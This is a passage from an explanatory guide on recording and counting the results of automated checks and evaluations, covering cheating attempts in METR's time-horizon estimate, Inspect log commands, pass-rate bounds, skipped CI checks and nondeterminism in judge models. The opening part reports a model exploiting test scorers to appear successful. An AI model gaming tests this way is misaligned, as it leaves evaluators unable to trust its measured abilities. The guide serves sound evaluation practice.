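| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Both higher estimates lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, so that interval doesn't cover the uncertainty about how to treat cheating. The model's rank also changes. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

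Each treatment has some merit, but also a drawback. Counting cheating attempts as failures is natural because the model has not solved the task as set, but it might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting them as successes credits the model with programming ability that it didn't demonstrate. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval is so wide that the estimate is of little use.

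METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

An evaluator in this position should record the attempt as failed, with the reason "exploited the test", and keep the scorer's original verdict and the evidence of the exploit. A reader who prefers another treatment can then pick out these attempts and recalculate the score.

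Inspect's `inspect log exclude` command replaces a sample's scores with NaN ("not a number"), which removes the sample from the metrics. A separate command, `inspect log zero`, gives the sample the score of an empty attempt. To use it, the evaluator first runs the sample again with a solver that does nothing, and Inspect then copies the resulting score into the original log. Writing in a zero could be wrong because doing nothing is sometimes the correct behaviour, as in a test of whether an AI agent leaves a protected file alone.

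Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves six, fails two and exploits the scorer in the other two. If the evaluator counts the exploits as successes, the score is 80%. If the evaluator excludes them, the score is six out of eight, or 75%. If the evaluator scores them as empty attempts and an empty attempt earns zero, the score is 60%.

Both commands keep the earlier score and record who made the change and why. However, if the sample ended in an error, a later retry runs it again, and the new result replaces the exclusion or the zero. The zero command works only for samples with text identifiers, which is another reason to call a transcript T-0417 rather than 417.

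### Several rules for one case

Suppose the company applies three rules to each transcript: no disclosures, confirmation of the caller's identity, and an announcement that the call is being recorded. A transcript must meet all three. If it fails one, it fails overall, whatever the other results are, so a failure outranks an inconclusive result. If there is no failure but one result is inconclusive, the transcript might still break that rule, so the company can't call it a pass. An inconclusive result therefore outranks a pass. With failed = 0, inconclusive = ½ and passed = 1, the combined result is the lowest of the three:

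combined result = min(r₁, r₂, r₃)

TTCN-3 applies the same order as a test proceeds, so the verdict can get worse, from "pass" to "inconc" to "fail", but never better. If meeting any one rule is enough, the combined result is instead the best individual result. Some of Carroll's tests worked this way, in groups where the software had to pass only one test.

The calculation ignores rules that don't apply. An unassessed rule should prevent a pass, just as an inconclusive one does, because the missing check might have found a failure. XCCDF is inconsistent about this. NIST writes that a group of checks joined by AND passes only if every check in it passes. But the truth table that tools must use gives "pass" when one check passes and another is "notchecked", although "error" and "unknown" do prevent a pass. If a tool supports only one of ten checks in a group and that one passes, the whole group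 passes.

Reviewing all failures before inconclusive results can delay serious cases if some rules matter more than others. For example, the company's staff would review a transcript that failed because the agent forgot to announce the recording before an inconclusive one in which the agent may have read out a stranger's bank details. It would be better to sort by the seriousness of the rule and then by the result, which requires a separate result for each rule.

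False overall failures also become more likely as the number of rules grows. Suppose the judge model wrongly reports a failure in 1% of the cases that meet a rule, and the company applies 20 rules. If the errors are independent, a transcript that meets all 20 rules still has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of failing overall.

Combining results can also lose detail within a single rule. For a firewall with three network interfaces, XCCDF allows either one result per interface or one combined result. An administrator who gets only a combined failure knows that at least one interface needs attention but has to find out which.

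### Pass or fail at the point of decision

People who act on results often have only two options. If the company wants to send its transcripts to an outside research firm, for example, it can either send each one or hold it back. A clerk who sees "inconclusive" has to guess which to do. Different clerks may guess differently, and under time pressure they may let doubtful transcripts through. A simple pass or fail avoids this and is easier to build into a program that sends the files automatically.

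The company can derive such an output from the fuller record, but it needs a written policy for doing so. For example, it could send transcripts marked "passed" or "not applicable" and hold back all others, which would mean sending 850 and holding back 150. A different decision may need a different policy. When deciding which calls to raise with its agents, the company should use only the 60 failures, because an agent isn't responsible for a tool error or an exhausted budget.

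Both outputs come from the same 1,000 results, but nobody could identify the 60 failures from a list that contains only "send" and "hold". The company should keep the policy in the record with a version number, because a change in the policy can change the output even if every result stays the same.

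## Counting the cases in scope and the cases left unchecked

Before the run, the company fixes its scope list, which identifies every case in scope. The list can be a plain file with one case identifier on each line, and it should also give the selection rule, such as "all service calls in August 2026 that have a transcript". Facts that are easy to collect, such as the length and date of each call, are worth adding because the company can use them later to see whether the unchecked transcripts resemble the rest.

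A case may have to drop out after the list is final. If a customer asks the company to delete a call while the check is running, the call's identifier should stay on the list, with the result "not assessed" and the reason "deleted on request". Removing it would reduce the total to 999 and hide the fact that a call was left unchecked.

### Comparing identifiers

The program's results file also has an identifier on each row. Comparing the two files can turn up three kinds of discrepancy:

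| Discrepancy | What the comparison finds | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | An identifier on the scope list without a result | The program never sent the transcript |
| Extra case | A result whose identifier isn't on the list | A test file left over from debugging |
| Duplicate | Two or more results for one identifier | A retry added a row |

Comparing only the totals can miss omitted, extra and duplicate cases. Suppose a company's scope list has 1,000 transcripts, and its results file leaves out five of them, contains three others twice, and includes two that aren't on the list. The file then has 1,000 − 5 + 3 + 2 = 1,000 rows, the same number as the list, although the company never checked five of its transcripts.

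In the transcript run, the comparison shows 40 missing identifiers, which the company records as "not assessed" with the reason "budget". The company should leave any extra cases out of the counts and mention them separately. It also needs to set a rule for duplicates before the run, such as "the first completed result counts". Otherwise, somebody could keep whichever result looked better.

### A total from outside the tool

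A checking tool can count only the cases it has loaded. If its loading code skips files whose names have an unexpected ending, those files are missing from both the results and the total, so the tool can report that it completed 100% of the cases. An Inspect-format log on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, provides a harmless example. The dataset has 4,321 questions, but someone limited the run to two, probably to test the set-up. The log lists two identifiers. Inspect calculates the expected number of samples from the selected part of the dataset, so it treats a run like this as complete after two questions.

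Some Inspect tasks also create new samples during the run. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* says that the log for such a task records only the identifiers of the samples it started with. Software faults are another reason to keep a total outside the log. Inspect had a bug that caused it to read truncated logs as empty. UK AISI fixed the bug, and such logs now raise an error.

The company's telephone system would be a good outside source, since it counts calls for billing, independently of the check. Suppose it shows 1,025 calls in August, but the company has only 1,000 transcripts. The company should find out why the other 25 are missing. The recording equipment may have failed, for example. Those calls were never in scope, but a reader interested in all August calls needs to know about them.

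### The counting identity

Every case in scope must end up in exactly one category, so every report should satisfy this equation:

in scope = passed + failed + inconclusive + not assessed + not applicable

For the transcript run:

1,000 = 850 + 60 + 30 + 60 + 0

The company should count each category from the rows of the record. If it instead calculates "not assessed" by subtracting the other categories from 1,000, the equation will always balance, even if 15 failures are missing, because those 15 will be counted as not assessed. With several rules, the equation has to hold for each rule separately. It should also hold for parts of the list, such as one week's calls, and checking those parts makes an error easier to locate.

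### Flow diagrams in medicine

Medical researchers do this kind of accounting with a diagram from CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials. The diagram shows how many participants reached each stage of a trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) combines it with a checklist of 30 items. The blank diagram from CONSORT (2026) has boxes for people who were ineligible or declined to take part, those who did not receive the treatment, those who dropped out, and those left out of the analysis. Most of these boxes have spaces for reasons as well as numbers.

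A completed diagram is easy to check. The *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* from ISRCTN, a registry of clinical trials, starts with 76 people. Eight did not meet the criteria and eight declined, so the researchers randomised the remaining 60. In another trial in the registry, a group of 33 lost one participant to injury or illness, and the researchers analysed the other 32, who are the only ones a reader of the results alone would see.

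The same layout works for the transcripts:

```
In scope                                  1,000
    never sent, budget ran out               40
Sent to the judge model                     960
    broke off, tool error                    20
Check completed                             940
    inconclusive                             30
Decided                                     910
    passed                                  850
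    failed                                   60
```

Each main line gives the number of cases on the main line above it, minus those lost in between. CONSORT's diagram starts before randomisation, with everyone the researchers assessed for eligibility. The company could also start with all 1,025 calls and show that 25 had no transcript.

In *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) also ask researchers to report losses and exclusions after randomisation for each group, with reasons, and to state why a trial ended or was stopped. The reason for stopping matters for automated checks too, since a run that ended because the money ran out is less suspicious than one the operator stopped when the pass rate reached 95%.

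STARD, the corresponding guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, is an even closer match, because a diagnostic test gives a result for each person, much as the judge model does for each transcript. Its diagram has separate branches for positive, negative and inconclusive results, and each branch shows how many people also had the reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the disease. The company would similarly add how many of the passed, failed and inconclusive transcripts a person had also read, with a separate count for each result.

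### Rates and their limits

Three calculations with the same counts give different pass rates:

| Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Passed ÷ decided cases | 850 ÷ 910 = 93.4% |
| Passed ÷ completed checks | 850 ÷ 940 = 90.4% |
| Passed ÷ all cases in scope | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85.0% |

If the rule did not apply to some transcripts, the company would still include them in the counting identity but exclude them from the denominators. Some tools supply more than one denominator. According to Letta's *Understanding results*, the AI agent platform's evaluation tool reports both the total number of samples, including those with errors, and the number that completed without errors.

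The company has no verdict on 90 of the 1,000 transcripts, so none of the three rates is the share of all 1,000 that meet the rule. It can still calculate limits for that share, which is 85.0% if all 90 break the rule and (850 + 90) ÷ 1,000 = 94.0% if all 90 meet it. These limits require no assumption about the undecided transcripts, but errors in the 910 verdicts could put the real share outside them.

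For anything between the bounds, the company has to assume a pass rate q for the undecided transcripts:

pass share = (850 + 90q) ÷ 1,000

If half of the 90 undecided transcripts would pass (q = 50%), the pass rate for the whole collection is 89.5%. Anyone who quotes the decided cases' rate of 93.4% for the whole collection is assuming that undecided transcripts would pass at that same rate (q = 93.4%), or about 84 of the 90. That assumption is optimistic, because the overall rate would be only 0.6 percentage points higher if all 90 passed.

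The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases that are undecided, here 9 percentage points. A larger collection doesn't narrow the gap if the same share stays undecided. With ten times as many transcripts in each category, 10,000 in all, the bounds would still be 85.0% and 94.0%. The company can narrow the gap only by deciding more of the cases. If it ran the check on the 60 unassessed transcripts, with 50 passing and 10 failing, the bounds would move to 90.0% and 93.0%.

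Bounds for failures are also worth calculating. The number of transcripts with a disclosure lies between 60 and 150, so the worst case is two and a half times the best. That difference matters to a company that has to notify the people concerned, and it is harder to see in the range "85% to 94%".

The rate for decided cases can rise when a check gets worse. Suppose the company switches to a judge model that returns "cannot tell" more often, and the next 1,000 transcripts result in 700 passes, 20 failures and 280 undecided cases. The rate for decided cases rises from 93.4% to 97.2%, but the bounds are now 70.0% and 98.0%, so the company has learned much less about its transcripts.

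### Why unfinished cases may differ

Dropping the undecided cases can skew the results, because cases that time out usually aren't a random selection. A judge model takes longer to process the transcript of a long call, and a long call also gives the agent more chances to read out the wrong address.

Another example collection has 1,000 transcripts, of which 900 are short and 100 are long. Disclosures occur in 45 of the short transcripts (5%) and 40 of the long ones (40%), so 91.5% of the collection meets the rule. If 60 of the long transcripts time out, including 24 with a disclosure, then 61 of the remaining 940 contain a disclosure and the pass rate rises to 93.5%. If all 100 long transcripts time out, the pass rate is 95.0%. The company could therefore raise its pass rate by shortening the time limit.

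Tool errors can have a similar effect, because only transcripts with a name or number to look up can end in one. Suppose the judge model called the look-up tool for 300 of the 910 decided transcripts, and all 60 failures were among those 300. The failure rate for transcripts that need the tool would then be 20%. At that rate, about four of the 20 transcripts that broke off would have failed, compared with about one at the overall failure rate of 6.6%.

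Leaving out the 40 transcripts that the program never sent is harmless only if their position at the end of the queue was unrelated to their content. If the program worked through August in order, they are all from the last days of the month, when a new team might have started. A random order avoids this problem. UK AISI makes random order the main practical requirement for optstop, its tool for ending evaluations early, because queue order could otherwise bias early estimates.

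How a tool classifies a timeout can also change the result. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect doesn't count a sample as an error when it reaches its limit on time, messages or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Inspect stops the sample and scores what it has produced so far, nearly always as "incorrect". By default, a sample that ends in an error gets no score. A slow case may therefore lower the pass rate if the tool treats the timeout as a limit, but be left out of the rate if the tool treats it as an error. Inspect records which limit stopped a sample, so a reviewer can find these cases and recalculate the rate.

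### Where cases disappear

Cases can drop out at almost any stage:

| Stage | What happens | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The program loads only some files, such as calls in English | Missing identifiers |
| Size limit | The program skips files above a certain length | Missing identifiers, mostly of long calls |
| Sampling | A setting restricts the run to part of the collection | The configuration, missing identifiers |
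| Early stopping | The program ends the run when the results seem clear enough | A list of skipped cases, if the tool keeps one |
| Crash | Finished results never reach the log file | The run status, missing identifiers |
| Ignored errors | The program doesn't log cases that broke off | Missing identifiers |
| Overwriting retry | A new result replaces the old one | Only an older copy or a log of attempts |

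Some of these losses are deliberate and do no harm if they appear in the record. Inspect lets evaluators write their own early stopping rule, for instance to skip further attempts at a question the model has already answered correctly several times. As UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes, the log then lists every skipped sample, and the rule can attach a reason to each. The company could copy these samples into its record as "not assessed, stopped early".

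Ignored errors are riskier. For large evaluations, LangChain describes running every example first with `error_handling='ignore'`, which keeps runs with errors out of the log, and then identifying the unsuccessful examples and rerunning them. This is sensible as long as somebody does the rerun. If nobody does, the log contains only the successes, and a reviewer could find the other examples only in the dataset.

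A retry that overwrites earlier results is harder to detect because no case goes missing. Suppose an operator repeats the check on the 60 failed transcripts, 15 of them pass this time, and the program replaces the old rows. The counting identity still balances, but the results now contain 45 failures instead of 60. A reviewer could discover this only if the record kept every attempt.

### Attempts and cases

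An attempt is one execution of the check on one case. Evaluators often make several attempts per case because a model's answers vary. In Inspect, each round of attempts is an epoch, and the field `total_samples` is the number of samples in the dataset multiplied by the number of epochs. With three epochs, `total_samples` for the 1,000 transcripts would be 3,000.

If 90 of those 3,000 attempts broke off, the company might have 30 transcripts with no completed attempt, or 90 transcripts with two completed attempts each. The attempt total is the same either way, so the company has to count distinct case identifiers. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes the columns needed to do this in tables made from Inspect logs. The column `id` identifies the case in the dataset, `epoch` gives the round, and `sample_id` is unique to each sample across all logs. Counting `sample_id` values gives the number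 of attempts, and counting distinct `id` values within a single task gives the number of cases.

Inspect can also add attempts by automatically repeating a sample after an error, up to a limit the user sets, and it keeps the earlier errors with the sample. UK AISI warns that this may distort the results if the errors occur mainly with certain inputs, because those inputs get more chances. Suppose the judge model is equally likely to pass or fail a borderline transcript, and half of its "fail" replies crash the parser. On average, four attempts produce two passes, one failure and one crash. If the program retries after every crash until it gets a result, the transcript passes two-thirds of the time instead of half. UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others.

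Users can also retry a whole run with the command `inspect eval-retry`. Inspect then writes a new log with the same task identifier, reuses the completed samples and leaves the old log in place. Keeping the old log makes the record more complete, but a reviewer who loads every log in the folder will count the reused transcripts twice. She could load only logs with the status "success", but she would then miss any run that ended in an error and was never retried. Inspect can list those runs with `inspect log list --retryable`.

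### What a run's status means

Inspect gives each run one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| started | The run is still going, or the process died | Finished samples may be missing from the log |
| cancelled | Someone cancelled the run | Some samples may have no result |
| error | An error stopped the run, or too many samples had errors | The log keeps the completed samples |
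| success | The run ended within its tolerance for errors | Some samples may still have no score |

After a crash, Inspect can often restore finished samples from a separate database on the same machine. It keeps this database for three days after the process ends, so an operator who waits longer may be unable to recover them.

Whether a run ends as a "success" depends on the `fail_on_error` setting. By default, the first sample error ends the run. With the value 0.1, Inspect tolerates errors in up to 10% of the samples, so the transcript run, with tool errors in 2%, could end as a success. With the value false, sample errors never make the run fail. Inspect's documentation tells users to check for "success" before they analyse a log. Users also need the number of scored and unscored samples, which the log records for each scorer.

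If the operator of the transcript run noticed that the budget was nearly gone and told Inspect to finish the samples in progress and abandon the queue, the field `total_samples` would still show the planned 1,000. Inspect's developers therefore added `logged_samples`, which counts the samples that the run resolved and should be 960 here. The field `completed_samples` counts the 940 that finished without an error. These three numbers correspond to the first three main lines of the flow diagram if the dataset contained everything on the scope list.

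### Runs that checked nothing

A run that examines no cases finds no failures, and some systems report this as a success. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, lets a project require automated checks before anyone can merge a change into a protected branch. GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if the check is required.

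Whether a skipped check blocks a merge depends on how it was skipped, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. If a filter skips a whole workflow, for instance because a change touches none of the relevant files, the required check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge. If a condition skips a single job, its status is "Success". A job that is skipped because a job it depends on failed may not block the merge either.

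This last situation could easily arise at the company. Suppose one job exports the transcripts, a second job checks them, and only the second is required. If the export fails, GitHub skips the check, and the merge may go ahead even though no transcript was examined. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to the required job so that it runs regardless of how the export ends. The company also needs its own copy of the results, because GitHub archives check data after 400 days and deletes it 10 days later.

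CircleCI, which runs such checks for GitHub projects, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes too. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it then decided not to report them at all, so that developers can't bypass required checks through a skipped job. As a result, a job skipped for a good reason may hold up a change.

Testing tools have the same difficulty. Pytest, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, returns a number called an exit code when it finishes. Other programs generally treat any code except 0 as a failure. Pytest's *Exit codes* lists 0 for a run in which all tests passed and 5 for a run that collected no tests. In an example from Code Maven's *No test selected*, a search term matches none of five tests, so pytest deselects all five and returns 5. This can be confusing because the screen shows no failed test. Users can install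 a plugin that changes the exit code, so a reviewer should find out whether the team did.

Python's developers disagreed about whether their own testing tool, unittest, should do the same. In *Unittest*, a discussion on the Python forum, one participant reported that such a rule had been very useful at work because it caught files in which someone had forgotten the line that starts the tests. *unittest*, an exchange on a Python mailing list, includes the objection that some test files are meant for one operating system and should skip everything on the others. Both examples are valid, but a single exit code can't distinguish tests left unassessed because of a forgotten line from tests that don't apply to the operating system. Since version 3.12, unittest has also returned 5 when it runs no tests.

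Exit code 5 catches only an empty run. If a mistyped filter selects only one of 500 tests and that test passes, pytest returns 0. The company's program can guard against both problems by comparing the results with the scope list and withholding the pass rate until every identifier is accounted for. If the program had opened an empty folder by mistake, the comparison would show 1,000 unassessed transcripts, and the bounds on the pass share would be 0% and 100%.

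## Why a model-based check can answer differently on a rerun

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting in the company's record. If a reviewer reruns the check on transcript T-0417 with the stored prompt and the recorded settings, the judge model may reply "PASS" instead of "FAIL". That difference does not by itself show that someone has altered the record.

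### Scores, temperature and the choice of a token

A language model produces its reply one token at a time. For each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new scores for the next token.

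If PASS and FAIL are the only possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the gap d between their scores:

probability of the less likely answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(d / T))

| Score gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 45.0% | 26.9% |

If a check answers PASS with probability p and FAIL otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When the logits of the two answers differ by 2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disagreement from 21% to 3.5%. Lowering the temperature helps much less when the two answers are nearly tied.

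Some software lets the user fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, so that each run uses the same random numbers. But if the token probabilities shift slightly between runs, a random number close to the boundary between two tokens can still select a different token.

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding. It involves no chance, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same reply.

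### Rounding and the size of the batch

With greedy decoding, the reply can change only if the scores change, and they can change because computers round. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

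Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions still matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the test produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A model's scores come from many sums, most of them far longer than this one.

Models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel, and a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. A large batch provides enough work for each core to do complete sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four blocks of 250, give each block to a different core and add the four subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which may change the last digits of the result. The company's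 transcript could therefore get a slightly different score on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet Sunday night.

The difference usually has no effect, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it changed the output. In one reply to a question, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another reply to the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

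From that point on, the model continues from a different text, and its later scores can differ by far more than a rounding error. A judge model that explains its verdict before giving it may reach the same verdict with a differently worded explanation, or it may reach the opposite verdict.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much replies vary at temperature 0. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model that anyone can download, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times.

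All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the replies also diverged later.

They then replaced some of the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning they add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations needed this change: matrix multiplication, attention (which relates each token to earlier ones) and a step that rescales numbers. For attention, they fixed the size of the blocks each sum is split into, instead of the number of blocks. A sum of 1,000 numbers, for example, is always split into three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

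With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, so the rate of 80 distinct replies in 1,000 may not be typical, and different replies can still give the same verdict. But the experiment is strong evidence that the kernels caused the variation, because changing only the kernels eliminated it.

They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 replies of 90 to 110 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The final version, which the team had made little effort to optimise, took about 1.6 times as long as the standard one.

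### Batch size or parallel execution

A common alternative explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of additions can vary even when the batch stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this view with a quote from Yuan and colleagues, who wrote that results can vary with the execution order of parallel threads.

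He's team agrees that rounding is the underlying problem but disputes the role of timing. Calculating a model's scores usually involves no atomic adds, because software can divide the work in ways that keep the order of additions fixed with almost no loss of speed. The team multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. On this account, a server that receives the same set of requests gives the same replies, and individual users see variation because they don't control which other requests the server receives.

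Which explanation is right matters if the company runs its own server and checks one transcript at a time. If batch size is the cause, the server should repeat its answers as long as the hardware and software stay the same, but if timing were the cause, the answers might still differ. The Feynman experiment supports batch size, since the cores were still working in parallel when all 1,000 replies agreed.

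The main results of Yuan and colleagues don't depend on the answer, because they changed the set-up deliberately. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and with batches of 8, 16 or 32, which makes 12 configurations. They repeated this in three number formats. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, were:

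| Format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0.12 points |

The 9.15-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 mathematics problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, individual changes largely cancel out in the score, but the wording still varied. The 12 configurations didn't all produce the same reply for over 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

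The two models that don't reason at length varied less on AIME'24, with standard deviations below 2 points in BF16. A judge model that writes a long analysis before its verdict probably also varies more between reruns than one that replies with a single word, because each extra token is another chance for a near tie.

FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token ranks first, though the order of additions may still vary. Batch-invariant kernels don't shrink the errors but make them the same every time. Using FP32 throughout takes twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 and calculates in FP32. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged.

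### Deterministic serving since 2025

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now have modes based on batch-invariant kernels. Users have to switch them on. With SGLang's standard settings, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%, according to Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*.

According to the same paper, batch size also affects the result through the choice of kernel. A server chooses among several kernels partly by batch size, and two kernels can round the same sum differently even if each is batch-invariant. The deterministic modes avoid this by always using one conservative kernel for each operation, but they take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Xin and colleagues instead fix the few values that the choice of kernel depends on, and report 1.04 to 1.17 times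 the standard latency.

The modes also don't guarantee identical scores for every model and situation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores bit by bit under different conditions. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, the vLLM and SGLang modes both produced mismatches in every type of test. For example, one vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change a token.

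One of their tests covers a situation that would arise in the transcript run, where all 1,000 prompts contain the same rubric. If the rubric comes first in each prompt, the server can save time by storing its calculations for the rubric and reusing them. The first transcript then needs a full calculation, while later ones start from the stored values. With some kernels, starting from stored values changes the order of additions. A reviewer who reruns only T-0417 may therefore get different scores from those in the full run, even on a server with no other users.

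Slower processing also affects other users. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed deterministic processing reduced the output of the whole batch by 56%, so a provider has a reason not to offer such a mode to everyone. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method, which uses padding to keep the shape of the calculation constant and processes 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant software. For a company that runs its own judge model on 1,000 transcripts, the slowdown hardly matters because it might add only a few minutes.

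### Hardware, providers and tools

Batch-invariant kernels work only within a fixed set-up. A different GPU type or a new software version may add the numbers in a different order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the kernels still depend on the GPU type. The number of GPUs also matters, because a model that runs on four GPUs adds together four partial results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues developed kernels that give identical results for different numbers of GPUs (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2025).

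Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of variation. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest routing scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which changes the later calculations much more than the rounding did. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, so other users' requests can affect the routing directly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists routing among the likely causes of changing verdicts but does not test it. The Feynman experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, and the replies all agreed once the kernels were batch-invariant, so routing caused no separate variation in that case.

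A provider may also redirect a model name to a newer version. Ayyagari used two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6, to rank the same ten models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts. The two versions disagreed on the order of about five of the 45 pairs of models. These were openly different versions, so the result illustrates what an unannounced switch could do but doesn't measure one. Providers also withdraw versions, and a reviewer then can't rerun the check at all. Ayyagari had planned a similar comparison for Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform retired the older version during the study.

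The provider may also switch to a quantised, lower-precision version of the same model, which affects every request regardless of batch. Runs after the switch may agree with each other but still differ from the original run.

A changed customer database can also alter the verdict. The reviewer can rule this out by returning the stored reply whenever the judge model calls the look-up tool. This works only if the judge model sends the same query as before. If it searched for "John Smith" last time and searches for "J. Smith" this time, there is no stored reply to return. Stored web searches have the same limitation.

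Finally, a longer reply can reach the length limit before giving a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict because the model had used up its 4,096 tokens, apparently by repeating itself. Ayyagari suspects the cause was an unusually low setting for the model's reasoning. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. In the transcript run the limit is 800 tokens, so a transcript that passed the first time could be marked "not assessed" on a rerun.

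### How often judge models change their verdicts

Ayyagari's main study repeated each judgement ten times at temperature 0. Four judge models on Google's cloud platform compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. The comparisons came from two sets of prompts, with 5,000 from Arena-Hard and 8,050 from AlpacaEval 2. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used two OpenAI models and 29 pairs of answers, deliberately chosen for their similar quality.

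| Study | Judge model | Temperature | Runs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 10 | 4.94% (Arena-Hard), 5.29% (AlpacaEval 2) |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.13%, 0.24% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 5.16%, 9.71% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 3.57% (Arena-Hard only) |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 50 | 13.3% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 10 | 2.8% |
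| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 50 | 13.9% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 10 | 7.9% |

The two studies define the flip rate differently, so the same behaviour gives a higher figure in Ayyagari's study than in Yagubyan's. Suppose a judge model returns PASS eight times and FAIL twice. Yagubyan measures the share of runs that differ from the majority, which is 20%. Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 16 of 45, or 36%.

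Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first in the 50-run series. GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer the first answer, so some of the changes at temperature 1 may come from the order. Ayyagari kept the order fixed, but Ayyagari's rates may be too low because the platform could have returned some stored replies instead of running the model again.

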